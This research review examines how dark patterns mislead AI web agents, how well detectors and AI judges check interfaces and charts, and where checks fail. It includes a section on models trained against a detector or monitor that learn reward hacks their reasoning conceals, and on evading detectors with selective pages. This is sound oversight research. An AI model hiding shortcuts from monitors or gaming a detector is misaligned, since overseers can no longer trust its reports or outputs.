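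Several teams have measured how often dark patterns mislead AI agents that browse the web, but shopping on a page is a different task from judging it. No one seems to have published a test of a dark pattern detector against an interface maker who adapts to it. The evidence about training comes mainly from models' written reasoning rather than from interfaces.

### Agents misled by the pages they visit

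*DECEPTICON* contains 700 web tasks, such as buying a bouquet for under $30. 600 of them run on websites written by AI models, and 100 run on saved copies of real sites. Each task has a dark pattern that the agent can avoid and still complete the task. The researchers ran six agents ten times on each task, and had 200 people carry out 1,600 tasks in total.

On the AI-written sites, the dark patterns worked on agents in 60 to 79% of attempts and on people in 31%. On the copies of real sites, the figures were 55 to 71% for agents and 33% for people. When the researchers removed the dark patterns from the AI-written sites, every agent completed at least 98.7% of the tasks, so the agents weren't struggling with ordinary navigation.

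| Type of dark pattern | Success against the six agents | Success against people |
|---|---|---|
| Obstruction | 86–100% | 44% |
| Social proof (claims about other customers) | 60–94% | 18% |
| Urgency | 50–88% | 23% |
| Sneaking | 50–86% | 55% |
| Forced action | 46–72% | 34% |
| Misdirection (including unequal buttons and trick questions) | 47–66% | 23% |

The gap was widest for social proof. On sneaking, the best agent did slightly better than people. An obvious hint about the site's intentions made little difference to another agent. When the researchers changed the web address to "evilwebsitetryingtotrickyou.com", the dark patterns succeeded in 65% of attempts, compared with 67% when the address looked like an ordinary shop's.

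### Why weak agents can look resistant

*DECEPTICON* reports that dark patterns worked better on larger models and on models that reasoned longer. The table covers four sizes of the openly available model Qwen2.5-VL, and Gemini 2.5 Flash with three limits on its reasoning, measured in tokens (words or parts of words). An agent can complete a task and also fall for the dark pattern, such as by buying the right bouquet with an unwanted vase. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the smallest possible share of attempts in which the agent did neither.

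| Model | Completed the task | Fell for the dark pattern | Did neither (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 3 billion parameters | 11.7% | 43.8% | 44.5% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 11.5% | 58.8% | 29.7% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 23.2% | 72.6% | 4.2% |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 38.6% | 73.7% | 0% |
| Gemini, 256 tokens | 16.4% | 38.5% | 45.1% |
| Gemini, 2,048 tokens | 38.5% | 57.7% | 3.8% |
| Gemini, 16,384 tokens | 26.9% | 71.2% | 1.9% |

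The smallest Qwen model may look resistant mainly because it got stuck, with nearly half of its attempts, if not more, leading nowhere. Among the attempts that had either outcome, it fell for the dark pattern at least 79% of the time, compared with at least 74% for the largest model. These figures therefore don't show that larger models are easier to mislead once they reach the dark pattern.

The evidence about reasoning is somewhat stronger. When its reasoning limit rose from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, Gemini completed fewer tasks and fell for more dark patterns, so greater competence can't easily explain the increase. In one task, a pop-up urged the agent to secure "Air Fryer B" before it disappeared. With a limit of 256 tokens, Gemini dismissed the pop-up as "classic marketing" and bought a different model. With the highest limit, it also closed the pop-up but later took the message as a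 possible clue that Air Fryer B was worth buying. But OpenAI's o3 barely changed, falling for 67% of the dark patterns at low reasoning effort and 70% at high effort, so this may not be true of reasoning models generally.

Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, found more direct evidence that weak agents avoid dark patterns by accident. They tested six agents, mostly using GPT-4o, on four purpose-built websites. With a single dark pattern present, the agents fell for it 41% of the time on average. Skyvern and BrowserUse, which were good at completing tasks, fell for it 72% and 69% of the time, while Agent-E, which was not, fell for it 12% of the time.

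The researchers watched 50 recordings in which the weaker agents had failed the task and avoided the dark pattern. In most of them, the agent had stalled or stopped before the dark pattern could take effect. A better measure of resistance is how often an agent completed the task without falling for the dark pattern. By this measure the six agents were much closer, at 13 to 22%, and Agent-E did best.

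Competent agents aren't all equally easy to fool, though. An agent called DoBrowser completed about as many tasks as Skyvern when there were no dark patterns, but it fell for 46% of dark patterns, compared with 72% for Skyvern.

### Why another benchmark found no gap

Guo and colleagues found much less difference between agents and people in 313 tasks on live consumer websites. The five agents fell for 32 to 38% of the dark patterns they responded to, and people fell for 32.5%. The overall difference was not statistically significant.

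People did about equally well in the two benchmarks, but agents fell for dark patterns roughly twice as often in *DECEPTICON* as in the tasks by Guo and colleagues. GPT-5 fell for 71% of them in *DECEPTICON* and 32% in the other tasks, although the two studies used different software to connect it to the browser.

The results differ partly because the benchmarks cover different dark patterns. Guo and colleagues had no category for obstruction, which misled agents most often in *DECEPTICON*. But both studies tested social proof, and agents avoided it at least 92% of the time in one and fell for it at least 60% of the time in the other.

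The difference probably comes from what the agents had to do. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a false claim of popularity appears beside a button for a free trial that the user never requested. An agent that follows its instructions will decline the trial whether or not it treats the claim as true. But an agent told to buy the "best" air fryer needs evidence about which one is best, and other customers' behaviour looks like evidence. If this is right, agents are fairly good at refusing unrequested offers and much worse at discounting unreliable information. That weakness matters for a judge, because its whole job is to weigh what is on the page.

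The models in both benchmarks, and those that Ersoy and colleagues tested, date from 2024 and 2025. Current models may do considerably better, but there seems to be no published retest.

### Noticing a dark pattern and resisting it

An agent can recognise a dark pattern and still do what the page's owner wants. One agent in *DECEPTICON* met a double-negative question that in effect asked whether it opposed a ban on sharing personal data. It correctly described the wording as deceptive, then misread it and agreed to share the data. Another noted that expensive express shipping was already selected, but decided it would probably want the item quickly.

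To measure how much warnings help, the researchers tested four agents under three conditions: no warning, general definitions and examples of dark patterns, and a specific warning that named the type on the site and explained how to avoid it.

| Warning | Fell for the dark pattern | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 23.4% |
| General | 62.7% | 42.6% |
| Specific | 46.1% | 58.3% |

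The specific warning reduced the dark patterns' success by 28.6 percentage points. In the intended system, a separate detector model would choose the warning, but in this test the researchers always supplied the right one. Dark patterns succeeded in nearly half of attempts even with this perfect detection.

Real detectors would help less. In a separate test, the same four models noticed the dark pattern at least once in 63 to 73% of tasks, or 68% on average. If a warning helps only when the detector has noticed something, then:

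success with a real detector = success with no warning − detection rate × reduction from a correct warning

This gives 74.7 − 0.68 × 28.6, or about 55%. Even that is probably optimistic, because a detector might notice the dark pattern only after the agent has acted on it.

Some of the benefit also came from warnings about urgency and social proof that simply told the agent to pick any other item. That works in a benchmark, but on a real site the low-stock message might be true and the item might be the best one. On misdirection, the agents did worse with a specific warning than with the general one, which is discouraging for pages like the invented cancellation page.

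Ersoy and colleagues got a similar result from a small test with two scenarios. Even when the instructions explained step by step how to avoid a particular dark pattern, the agents fell for it 43% of the time. The researchers conclude that detection alone is not enough to protect agents.

People can also resist dark patterns without noticing them. Several participants told Guo and colleagues that they close pop-ups by reflex and barely read them. This habit protects them from guilt-inducing messages, but not from a preselected box that they must find and untick. A detector's score is therefore a poor guide to how well its user is protected. Detection may be enough for a regulator, whose staff decide what to do next, but an agent or a shopper also has to respond correctly to the warning.

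### Blocking the click

A stronger protection is to let a second model block the agent's actions. In *Don't Click That*, Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2026) built DUDE, a system that checks every click before it happens. An evaluator model receives a screenshot, the task and the position of the proposed click. It classifies the click as legitimate, ineffective or deceptive, and gives its confidence. The system blocks any click not classified as legitimate, and the agent has to try something else.

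The evaluator learns from rewards that depend on its confidence, *c*, which lies between 0 and 1:

- reward for a correct answer = *c*
- reward for a wrong answer = −*a* × *w* × *c*

The severity weight *w* is 10 if the evaluator approves a deceptive click and 1 if it rejects a legitimate one. The factor *a* adjusts the penalty for clicks that are hard to classify, such as those near the edge of a button. Confident mistakes receive a larger penalty than less confident ones. After this training, another model summarises the evaluator's remaining mistakes as written guidance, which is added to the evaluator's instructions.

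The evaluator approved 9.8% of deceptive clicks with the severity weight and 27.5% without it. Its overall pass rate in the same test was only slightly lower without the weight, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy could easily have missed the difference.

Zhang and colleagues tested the full system on 200 tasks and report that DUDE reduced susceptibility by 53.8%. The table gives the results for three agents with the larger of two evaluators.

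| Agent's model | Deceptive clicks without DUDE | With DUDE | Tasks completed without DUDE | With DUDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 2.0% | 0.5% | 6.5% | 63.5% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 23.5% | 1.5% | 43.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 4.0% | 1.5% | 9.5% | 60.5% |

Two of these agents were rarely deceived to begin with. GLM's deceptive clicks fell from eight tasks to three, but before DUDE it mostly clicked on parts of the page that did nothing. Such agents benefited mainly because the evaluator rejected useless clicks. The result for UI-TARS is more convincing, since its deceptive clicks fell from 47 tasks to three and it also completed more tasks. When Zhang and colleagues gave only the written guidance to a larger commercial model, deceptive clicks fell from 25% to 19%, a much smaller improvement.

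DUDE's tests used static screenshots, so they provide little evidence about obstruction that builds up over several pages. Blocking a click also can't help when every available option benefits the company.

### From misled agents to misled judges

None of these experiments directly tests whether a page can sway a model that is judging it. Such a model has no purchase to complete, which removes one reason to comply with a pop-up. If it misses a dark pattern, it may have overlooked the evidence rather than been swayed by the page.

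Still, a few results suggest that a page's content could affect a judge. *DECEPTICON* describes some failures in which agents seemed unsure whether to follow the page's instructions or the detector's warning. Ersoy and colleagues found that some dark patterns worked only when others were present, so a page with several patterns might be harder to judge than each pattern alone.

Images may also make models easier to manipulate. In *DECEPTICON*, one agent fell for 45% of the dark patterns when it received only a text description of the page's elements and 65% when it also had a screenshot. The screenshot raised its task completion rate only from 42% to 47%. Ersoy and colleagues found that turning on vision made two of three agents more susceptible and the third less so. Judges still need screenshots, because they would otherwise miss unequal buttons altogether, but screenshots also expose them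 to more of what the designer intended to be persuasive.

A fairly simple way to test this directly would be to give a judge two pages with the same dark pattern, add text or images vouching for the design to only one of them, and compare the verdicts. Until someone does this, the idea that dark patterns can sway judges as well as agents is a reasonable but untested guess.

### Makers who adapt to a detector

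Almost all accuracy figures for detectors come from pages whose makers had no reason to evade detection. To measure how easily a detector can be gamed, researchers would have to let designers see its results and revise their pages over several rounds. They would then need to test each revised page on people to see whether it still steers them. If a page passes because it no longer does, the detector has worked as intended.

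The missing number is the share of detected designs that a maker could change to pass the detector while keeping most of their effect. This share could differ widely between two detectors with the same F1 score. Even a detector with high recall on an ordinary benchmark may be easy to fool, because a maker can concentrate on the cases it misses.

There is some indirect evidence that models depend on details people would ignore. Ersoy and colleagues altered the code or appearance of one subscription pop-up in eight ways, and three of the six agents behaved differently. Code changes that barely affected the pop-up's appearance cut BrowserUse's susceptibility by 42% relative to the original. The other three agents had always failed this task and never fallen for the pop-up, so neither their task success nor their susceptibility could drop further.

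This is evidence of brittleness more than of evasion. Task completion also fell, and the researchers suspect that the agents no longer understood the pop-up. Each variation had only three runs per agent, and none of the agents was acting as a detector. But a detector built on similar models could plausibly have the same weakness. AidUI also raised far more false alarms when researchers retested it on new screens, even though nobody was trying to fool it.

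A maker can game a detector by changing a design so that it passes but still affects people in the same way. A detector that looks for known phrases is easy to game, since the same message can usually be worded differently. A detector that compares the prominence of two buttons is harder to game, because the difference in prominence is also what steers people. But if the detector uses a fixed threshold, the maker can keep the imbalance just below it, and that imbalance may still have some effect.

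The practitioners whom Rossi and Parkin interviewed wanted open-source tools that a court could inspect, but open code also makes a detector easier to study and evade. Regulators could publish the code but keep confidential which websites they check and when. People would still examine the pages behind any legal case, so evading the detector would not necessarily prevent enforcement.

With selective presentation, the detector might never receive the harmful page. Websites already vary with a visitor's location, account and device, often for ordinary reasons. A website could also treat automated visitors differently from customers, much as some data brokers hid their deletion pages from search engines. A better classifier wouldn't help, because the page it received might be fair. An investigator would need to compare that page with what customers saw, using their screenshots or the company's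 records.

A maker can end up with pages that evade a detector without planning to. Suppose a detector finds 90% of dark patterns, and a company screens 20 manipulative versions of a page and keeps the best-selling version that passes. If the detector's mistakes on the versions were independent, the chance that at least one would pass is:

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

The real chance would probably be lower, because versions of one page are similar and a detector that catches one is likely to catch the others. But the company would still select for designs that sell well and the detector misses, even if nobody there had looked at how the detector works.

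### Training a model on a detector's score

Training can do the same thing on a much larger scale. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, each receives a reward, and training makes the highly rewarded kinds more likely. If a detector supplies part of the reward for writing web pages, the detector's mistakes become part of what the model learns.

A model rewarded for passing a detector will drift towards the dark patterns the detector misses only if something else favours dark patterns, such as a reward for sales or for time spent on the site. People often leave out this condition, but without that other pressure the model could just write fair pages, which should also pass.

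As an example with invented figures, suppose a model gets a reward of 1 if its page passes the detector, plus 0.4 if the page uses a dark pattern that increases sales.

| Design | Chance of passing | Average reward for passing | Average reward including sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair page | 95% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Fake countdown | 10% | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Unequal buttons | 70% | 0.70 | 1.10 |

With no reward for sales, the fair page is best. With it, training would favour unequal buttons. The fake countdown would disappear, and the detector would raise fewer alarms than if the model had used both tricks. More generally, a dark pattern beats a fair page when:

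extra reward from sales > reward for passing × (chance a fair page passes − chance the dark pattern passes)

If the detector never recognises a dark pattern, the two chances are about equal, so even a tiny gain in sales would be enough. Raising the reward for passing would help with dark patterns the detector sometimes catches, but would do almost nothing about the ones it always misses.

A milder problem can also arise without any reward for sales. About half of the components that Chen and colleagues collected under baseline instructions contained a dark pattern. Training against a detector could remove the kinds of dark pattern it recognises and leave the others about as common as before. The measured improvement would then be larger than the true one.

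There is little direct evidence from visual training. Nobody seems to have trained a page-writing model against a dark pattern detector and then measured how its pages affect users. Mehta and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both used reinforcement learning on web pages, but to train the models that do the checking. The closest observation, which involved no training, is that some of GPT-4o's repairs in the study by Schäfer and colleagues moved the manipulation from the wording to the buttons.

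### When a penalty reached a model's reasoning

Better evidence comes from Google's training of models that write out their reasoning before answering. Developers read this reasoning to look for reward hacks, which are shortcuts that score well without doing the task as intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

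The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning could easily have concluded that the model was hacking less.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. Unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned hacks would have fallen only from 89 to 80. These numbers are approximate because features associated with hacking aren't an exact count of hacks.

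Google compared this with a similar run after removing the reasoning from view, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which makes it more likely that the penalty caused the change. But the result comes from a small run that was not part of any production model, and one comparison can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Dragan and Popa cite the finding as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

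Models can also learn to hide shortcuts without any such penalty. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments on open models trained with a KL penalty, a common training term that discourages a model from moving too far from its original behaviour. A model trained this way learned to hack while its reasoning described actually solving the problem. The KL penalty may have discouraged admissions of hacking, though it isn't designed to, if honest descriptions of hacking were unlike anything the original model would write. Whatever the cause, innocent-looking reasoning is weak evidence that a model took no shortcuts.

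These findings apply most clearly to design rationales, since a model can change its explanation of a button without changing the button. They apply less clearly to the page itself. If a detector measures the difference between two buttons, it measures something that influences users, so a model that learned to satisfy it would often have to make the page fairer. Gaming is a greater danger when the detector relies on features only loosely connected to the harm, such as particular words, or misses the harmful part. For example, an agent that often misses hidden information would give a model little incentive to stop hiding it.

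### Making a detector harder to game

As a precaution, developers can keep some detectors and test pages out of training and use them only to measure the finished model. If the model scores much better on the detector it was trained against than on a hidden one, it has probably learned to exploit the training detector. This check becomes less reliable as developers use it to choose between models. If they try 50 versions and release the one with the best hidden score, they have also selected for the hidden detector's mistakes, though far less intensively than training would.

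Several different judges can also make gaming harder, as long as they miss different things. Suppose two judges each miss 30% of dark patterns. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 9%. But suppose 20% of dark patterns are in sections that neither judge opens. To miss 30% overall, each judge must then miss 12.5% of the rest, and the share that both miss is:

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125² ≈ 0.21

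A third judge with the same blind spot would reduce this only to about 20%. Adding judges also increases false alarms. If two independent judges each wrongly flag 13% of fair pages, about 24% of fair pages would be flagged by at least one of them.

Varying what the judges receive therefore probably matters more than using models from different companies. One judge could get the page code, another a screenshot, and a third the record of a whole cancellation process. The shopping agents that Guo and colleagues tested seemed to have complementary weaknesses. Those that received page elements coped better with pop-ups, while those that worked only from screenshots coped better with disguised adverts. It would be harder for a model to produce a misleading page that satisfies all these judges.

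Tests on users are the strongest check, because they measure the effect that detectors try to predict. Researchers could give people a goal, such as cancelling a plan, and randomly assign them to the model's page or a plain version. Smaller effects take many more people to detect, which raises the cost. In the experiment by Luguri and Strahilevitz, 11% of people signed up with the plain version and 26% with the mild dark patterns. Detecting a difference that large takes about 100 people per version, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of finding a real effect. Detecting a rise from 11% to 16% takes about 730 per version. A company could afford this for a sample of pages or for a widely used template, but not for every page a model writes.

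Asking people whether a page misled them would miss a lot, since 25 of the 29 participants in the study by Guo and colleagues believed that the planted dark patterns came from the websites themselves. Comparing what people did with what they had set out to do is a better measure.

Guo and colleagues suggest that AI agents could stand in for people in early tests, which would make it practical to check many more pages, but they warn that the results need checking against real human behaviour. The social proof results in *DECEPTICON* support that caution, because false claims about other customers misled most agents at least four times as often as they misled people. A developer who rewarded a model for pages that don't mislead simulated shoppers might remove tricks that most people already ignore and leave some that work only on people.

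## Whether the findings carry over to other visual outputs

Most research on automated checks for misleading design concerns dark patterns in websites and apps. AI models also produce charts, dashboards, slides and games. The argument that checks on these outputs will run into similar trouble has three premises:

1. Other visual outputs can also mislead people through their form while the words and numbers in them stay accurate.
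2. Detectors fail partly because of what they can observe and because the standards are unclear, so more capable models won't be enough to fix them.
3. AI-made outputs will be at least as hard to check as the pages that companies design.

If all three premises hold, automated checks of nonverbal output will probably miss much of what misleads people. But each premise faces a serious objection: an overseer can check many visual outputs against their source, AI models are improving quickly, and a company that designs pages to sell things is in a different position from a model in training. Charts are a good test of the first two premises because researchers can compare the impression a chart gives with the data behind it.

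### Accurate numbers in a misleading chart

Suppose two bars in a chart stand for 100 and 115. If the axis starts at zero, the second bar is 15% taller than the first. If the axis starts at 90, the second bar is two and a half times as tall, although the labels are still correct.

Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models*, tested how such changes affect AI models. They made 800 pairs of charts from real data tables. Both charts in a pair show the same data, but one has a single misleading feature, such as a truncated axis, an upside-down axis or a 3D effect. The benchmark has 100 pairs for each of eight kinds of misleading feature.

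Ten vision-language models answered the same question about both charts in each pair. They chose from seven ordered options, which ran, for example, from a strong decrease to a strong increase. The questions gave no hint that a chart might mislead, and a script worked out the correct option from the data table. Each model then received a Deception Score:

Deception Score = average of (error on the misleading chart − error on the faithful chart)

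The error is how many options the model's answer is from the correct one. If a model is one option off on the faithful chart and three off on the misleading one, that pair contributes 2. Subtracting the error on the faithful chart keeps ordinary chart-reading mistakes from counting as deception.

The researchers also tried a two-step method, in which the model first writes out the chart's data and axis settings, then answers using both the image and this description.

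| Model | Deception Score | Inverted axes only | Score with the two-step method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 0.25 | 2.57 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.32 | 1.99 | 0.21 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.42 | 2.19 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 1.97 | 0.26 |
| Pixtral 12B | 0.53 | 2.43 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 0.56 | 2.61 | 0.34 |
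| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.62 | 2.11 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.64 | 2.09 | 0.51 |

The average score is 0.41, and about 57% of it comes from inverted axes, which make a rising line appear to fall. Qwen3-VL 2B is probably less resistant to misleading charts than it looks. Its average without the inverted axes is slightly below zero, and it seems to have given the same answers to both charts in every pair with a truncated or dual axis. A misleading chart has less effect on a model that reads charts poorly, much as weak shopping agents avoid dark patterns by getting stuck.

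*ChartAttack* (Ortiz-Barajas, Tonglet and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled study in which misleading charts made by AI models also reduced human readers' accuracy, even though the data was unchanged. The first premise therefore holds for charts.

### From a misread chart to a wrong action

An overseer also needs to know whether such mistakes affect what an AI system does. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 140 pairs of web tasks that differ only in the chart. In each task, an agent reads a dashboard, chooses an option in a form, such as which region gets a priority review, and submits it. One option is right, one fits the chart's false impression, and one is irrelevant.

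Thirteen agents completed 77.4% of the tasks with normal charts and 43.2% with misleading ones. In 689 cases, an agent succeeded with the normal chart but failed with the misleading one. In 616 of these (89.4%), it chose the option that matched the false impression, so the charts led the agents to a particular wrong answer and didn't just confuse them. The researchers gave six of the agents a general warning about misleading charts, which raised their success on those charts only from 40.8% to 45.6%.

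Some of these charts also mislead in ways other than their visual form, such as by showing a selected period or having a title that conflicts with the trend. The pairs made by Mahbub and colleagues are therefore better evidence about visual form alone.

The results for successive models bear on the objection that models improve quickly.

| Model | Success with normal charts | Success with misleading charts |
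|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80.0% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.6% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 51.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% | 48.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.1% | 45.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.0% | 54.3% |

In each family, the newest model did best on misleading charts, but the second-newest did slightly worse than the model before it. Even the best agent failed nearly half of the misleading tasks.

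Reviewers confirmed that the correct conclusion could still be recovered from each misleading chart, and every task had one right answer, so missing evidence doesn't explain these failures. They seem to come from weaknesses in the models, which later models may overcome. The chart results therefore count somewhat against the second premise, but they don't directly test detection because neither benchmark required the models to say whether a chart was misleading.

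### Why a chart can be checked and a layout often cannot

Probably the best objection to extending the findings on dark patterns to charts is that a data table determines what a chart should look like. If the values are 100 and 115, the second bar should be 15% taller, and a program can calculate how far the drawing departs from that.

The two-step method is a version of this check for cases where only the image is available. It lowered the average Deception Score from 0.41 to 0.27, but Mahbub and colleagues found that it could fail at either step. Sometimes a model copied the values wrongly, and sometimes it noted that the axis was inverted but answered as if it weren't. The description also had an optional "visual warnings" field, which may have hinted that something was wrong.

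Someone overseeing an AI model can often skip the first step. A model usually draws a chart by writing plotting code from a table, so the overseer can ask for the code and the table and compare them with the image. Neither benchmark tested this, but it seems more reliable than asking another model to judge the chart.

Checking a chart against its data doesn't show whether the data was chosen misleadingly. For example, a chart of crime rates can match its table exactly but mislead by starting in an unusually peaceful year. *True (VIS) Lies* (2026), a study of 2,336 tweets about COVID-19, tested whether 16 models could recognise misleading charts, the rhetorical techniques used in them, and the likely intent behind those techniques. A data table doesn't contain these answers, so the study used 11 visualisation experts as a reference.

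A layout has nothing like a chart's data table to check it against. On the invented cancellation page, the "Keep my plan" button has almost six times the area of "Continue to cancel", but no external fact determines the correct ratio. Buttons of equal size seem right for cancelling a subscription, but not necessarily for a page that deletes someone's photos.

Parts of an interface do have a source to check against. A program can compare a displayed price with the shop's database, or test whether a button does what its label says. *WebRISE* (2026) evaluates generated pages this way, checking on 442 tasks whether the page responds to users' actions as the request requires. The 14 models that wrote the pages still had major difficulty with requirements that the request implied but didn't state. Fairness to users will often be one of these. The invented page could pass a test that pressing "Continue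 to cancel" ends the plan, even if few people find the button.

### AI judges of generated pages

When there is no source to check against, developers often ask another model to judge the result. In *WebDevJudge*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) collected 654 pairs of AI-written web pages, each pair made for the same request, and had experts pick the better page or call a tie. The best AI judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with the experts' labels 70.3% of the time, compared with 84.6% for people.

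Unclear standards caused much of the disagreement between people. In a trial on 100 pairs of pages, two experts with no shared criteria agreed 65% of the time. With a checklist for each request, agreement rose to 92% on a smaller set. Even without a checklist, they agreed 91% of the time when ties were left out, so they mostly disagreed about whether a difference was big enough to count, rather than about which page was better. Annotators face the same problem when they decide how unequal two buttons must be to form a dark pattern.

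The AI judges also had biases that people could correct for. When the researchers reversed the order of the pages, GPT-4.1 kept its verdict in only 83% of pairs, and in the rest it usually favoured the second page. The judges were too literal as well. One request called for a row to grade a "Demonstration", and they rejected a page that labelled the row "Presentation", despite instructions to accept equivalents.

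GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts 69.6% of the time from the code alone and 60.6% from the screenshot alone. Adding the screenshot to the code raised agreement by less than one point. The model may not have used the screenshot, it may have been unable to make out the details, or the screenshot may have contained little that wasn't already in the code.

A common test of whether a judge uses an image is to edit the image and see if the verdict changes. A judge that ignores the image will fail this test, but so will one that looks at it and can't make out the edit. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) therefore adds a test of whether the judge can detect a planted visual error using the original image. If a judge misses a faint button, larger images might help if it can't see the button, but would do little if it relies on the code.

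How often models agree with people also depends on the question. *MLLM as a UI Judge* (Luera, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) compared three older models' judgments with thousands of human ratings of 30 interfaces. When choosing between two interfaces, the best model agreed with people 60% of the time overall and 78% of the time on which was more interesting, but all three models were close to chance on which was easier to use. The best two models did little better than chance when people rated the interfaces similarly, but agreed with people about 90% of the time when the ratings were far apart.

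The Tencent Hunyuan Team's *ArtifactsBench* (2025) reports a much higher figure. Its judge receives the code, three screenshots taken before, during and after an interaction, and a checklist for the task. The judge's ranking of AI models was 94.4% consistent with the ranking from a website where people vote on generated pages. But a judge can rank models well while often being wrong about individual pages. Suppose people prefer model A's pages to model B's 60% of the time, and a judge agrees with people on 70% of pairs. If its mistakes are random, it will prefer A's pages 54% of the time (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3). Over the benchmark's 1,825 tasks, this would almost always be enough to put A first. An overseer who has to approve one page needs to know how accurate the judge is on individual pairs. *ArtifactsBench* reports accuracy of up to 91% on this measure in a study of 280 cases, though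 its pairs may have been easier than WebDevJudge's.

### Whether using the page helps

A judge that clicks through a page can observe things that code and screenshots don't show, but in the 2025 tests by Li, Zheng and colleagues, clicking through pages didn't improve the overall verdicts. Their agent agreed with the experts 60.6% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-4.1 did when it scored pages one at a time without clicking through them. When the agent couldn't operate a feature, it tended to report that the feature was broken.

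Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, got better results with newer models. They compared the models' choices between 6,858 pairs of pages, excluding ties, with the preferences of people who had spent one to ten minutes with the pages. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with these people 65.6% of the time when given the code, 67.6% with a screenshot added, and 69.1% with a record of an agent using each page. A second judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, showed no significant improvement.

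Interaction helped more when the question was precise. For a set of AI-written games, the judge had to say whether particular requirements worked, such as whether the player could stand on platforms. With interaction, the share of broken requirements it identified rose from 63.0% to 71.1%. Moving from the weakest to the strongest of three GPT-5.6 models raised the share from 65.2% to 71.1%, so even the best judge missed 29% of the broken requirements. In this test, what the judge could observe mattered about as much as how capable it was, which fairly directly supports the second premise.

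None of these studies examined whether a page manipulates people. A page can be attractive and work well while steering visitors towards something they don't want, and the people who voted had nothing to cancel or pay for. *Do MLLMs Capture How Interfaces Guide User Behavior?* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, using 300 pairs of designs from companies' A/B tests. The models had to predict which design in each pair led to more user actions, and showed only a limited understanding of this. Even perfect predictions wouldn't show whether a design is manipulative, because a manipulative design may have won its A/B test.

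### Whether AI-made outputs are harder to check

The third premise has the least evidence behind it. A single page made by AI may well be easier to check than a company's. A company can test a page on its customers for years and show an auditor a different version, but a model that writes one page for one user does neither. The model's overseer can also read the code, run the page without being blocked, repeat the request and ask for a version without the suspicious feature. The agent that audited data brokers had few of these advantages.

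The premise is more plausible for a model in training, because the model may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbot replies, notes that training can produce manipulation unintentionally, whereas traditional dark patterns usually come from deliberate decisions. If the manipulation was unintentional, an investigator would have no design meetings or internal emails to examine.

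Work on other kinds of output suggests that checking gets harder as models improve. Elasky and colleagues cite a study of four games, including one about hidden flaws in code, in which every oversight method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. They also cite a finding that larger models are better critics but write outputs that are harder to critique. If the critic improves along with the model it oversees, oversight could become either easier or harder overall. None of the four games involved images or interfaces.

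Chi and colleagues trained a page-writing model against a judge that had learned people's preferences from records of agents using pages. Compared with a model trained against a judge of code, it wrote 36% less code, and the share of its pages that failed to build fell from 18.7% to 11.5%. Counting dark patterns before and after training, which they didn't do, would be an easy way to test whether optimising for people's preferences makes pages more manipulative.

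### Oversight methods tried on images and interfaces

Researchers have tried several methods of scalable oversight on visual outputs, mostly to improve quality.

Critique is one of the more developed areas. *UXBench* (2026) has models explore a working interface, gather evidence of usability problems and write a report. It scores the report by whether it helps someone repair the interface, which is a useful standard because a vague complaint can sound right without helping. In the games studied by Chi and colleagues, a model that played the game to test its own repairs fixed 75.5% of broken requirements within five attempts, compared with 55.4% for one that only reread the code. A stronger model decided which repairs had worked, so these figures include its mistakes.

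Splitting a judgement into small checks also seems to help. *WebVR* (2026), a benchmark in which models recreate web pages from videos, compared general verdicts with a list of specific visual checks. The list raised agreement with design experts from 59–67% to 77–87%, depending on what the judge received. *WebDevJudge* found a similar benefit when judges scored pages one at a time, but little when they compared two pages directly. The list has to include the right check. A judge asked whether the two buttons are equally prominent would catch the invented cancellation page, but would miss the problem if asked only about fonts and spacing.

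Debate has been tested less in relevant settings. In *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025), models argued over questions about images before a judge that could not see the images. According to the paper, an eloquent model can mislead this judge by describing an image falsely. A debate about a web page could avoid some of this problem by letting the judge see the page, or by limiting debaters to claims that a program can check, such as a button's size. No published experiment seems to have had models debate whether an interface misleads people.

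Another option is to simulate users. *PerceptUI* (2026) develops AI agents that stand in for people in interface evaluation, an approach Guo and colleagues suggested for dark patterns. The weak results on predicting A/B tests are another reason to check such agents against real users.

### Comparing the cancellation page with a neutral version

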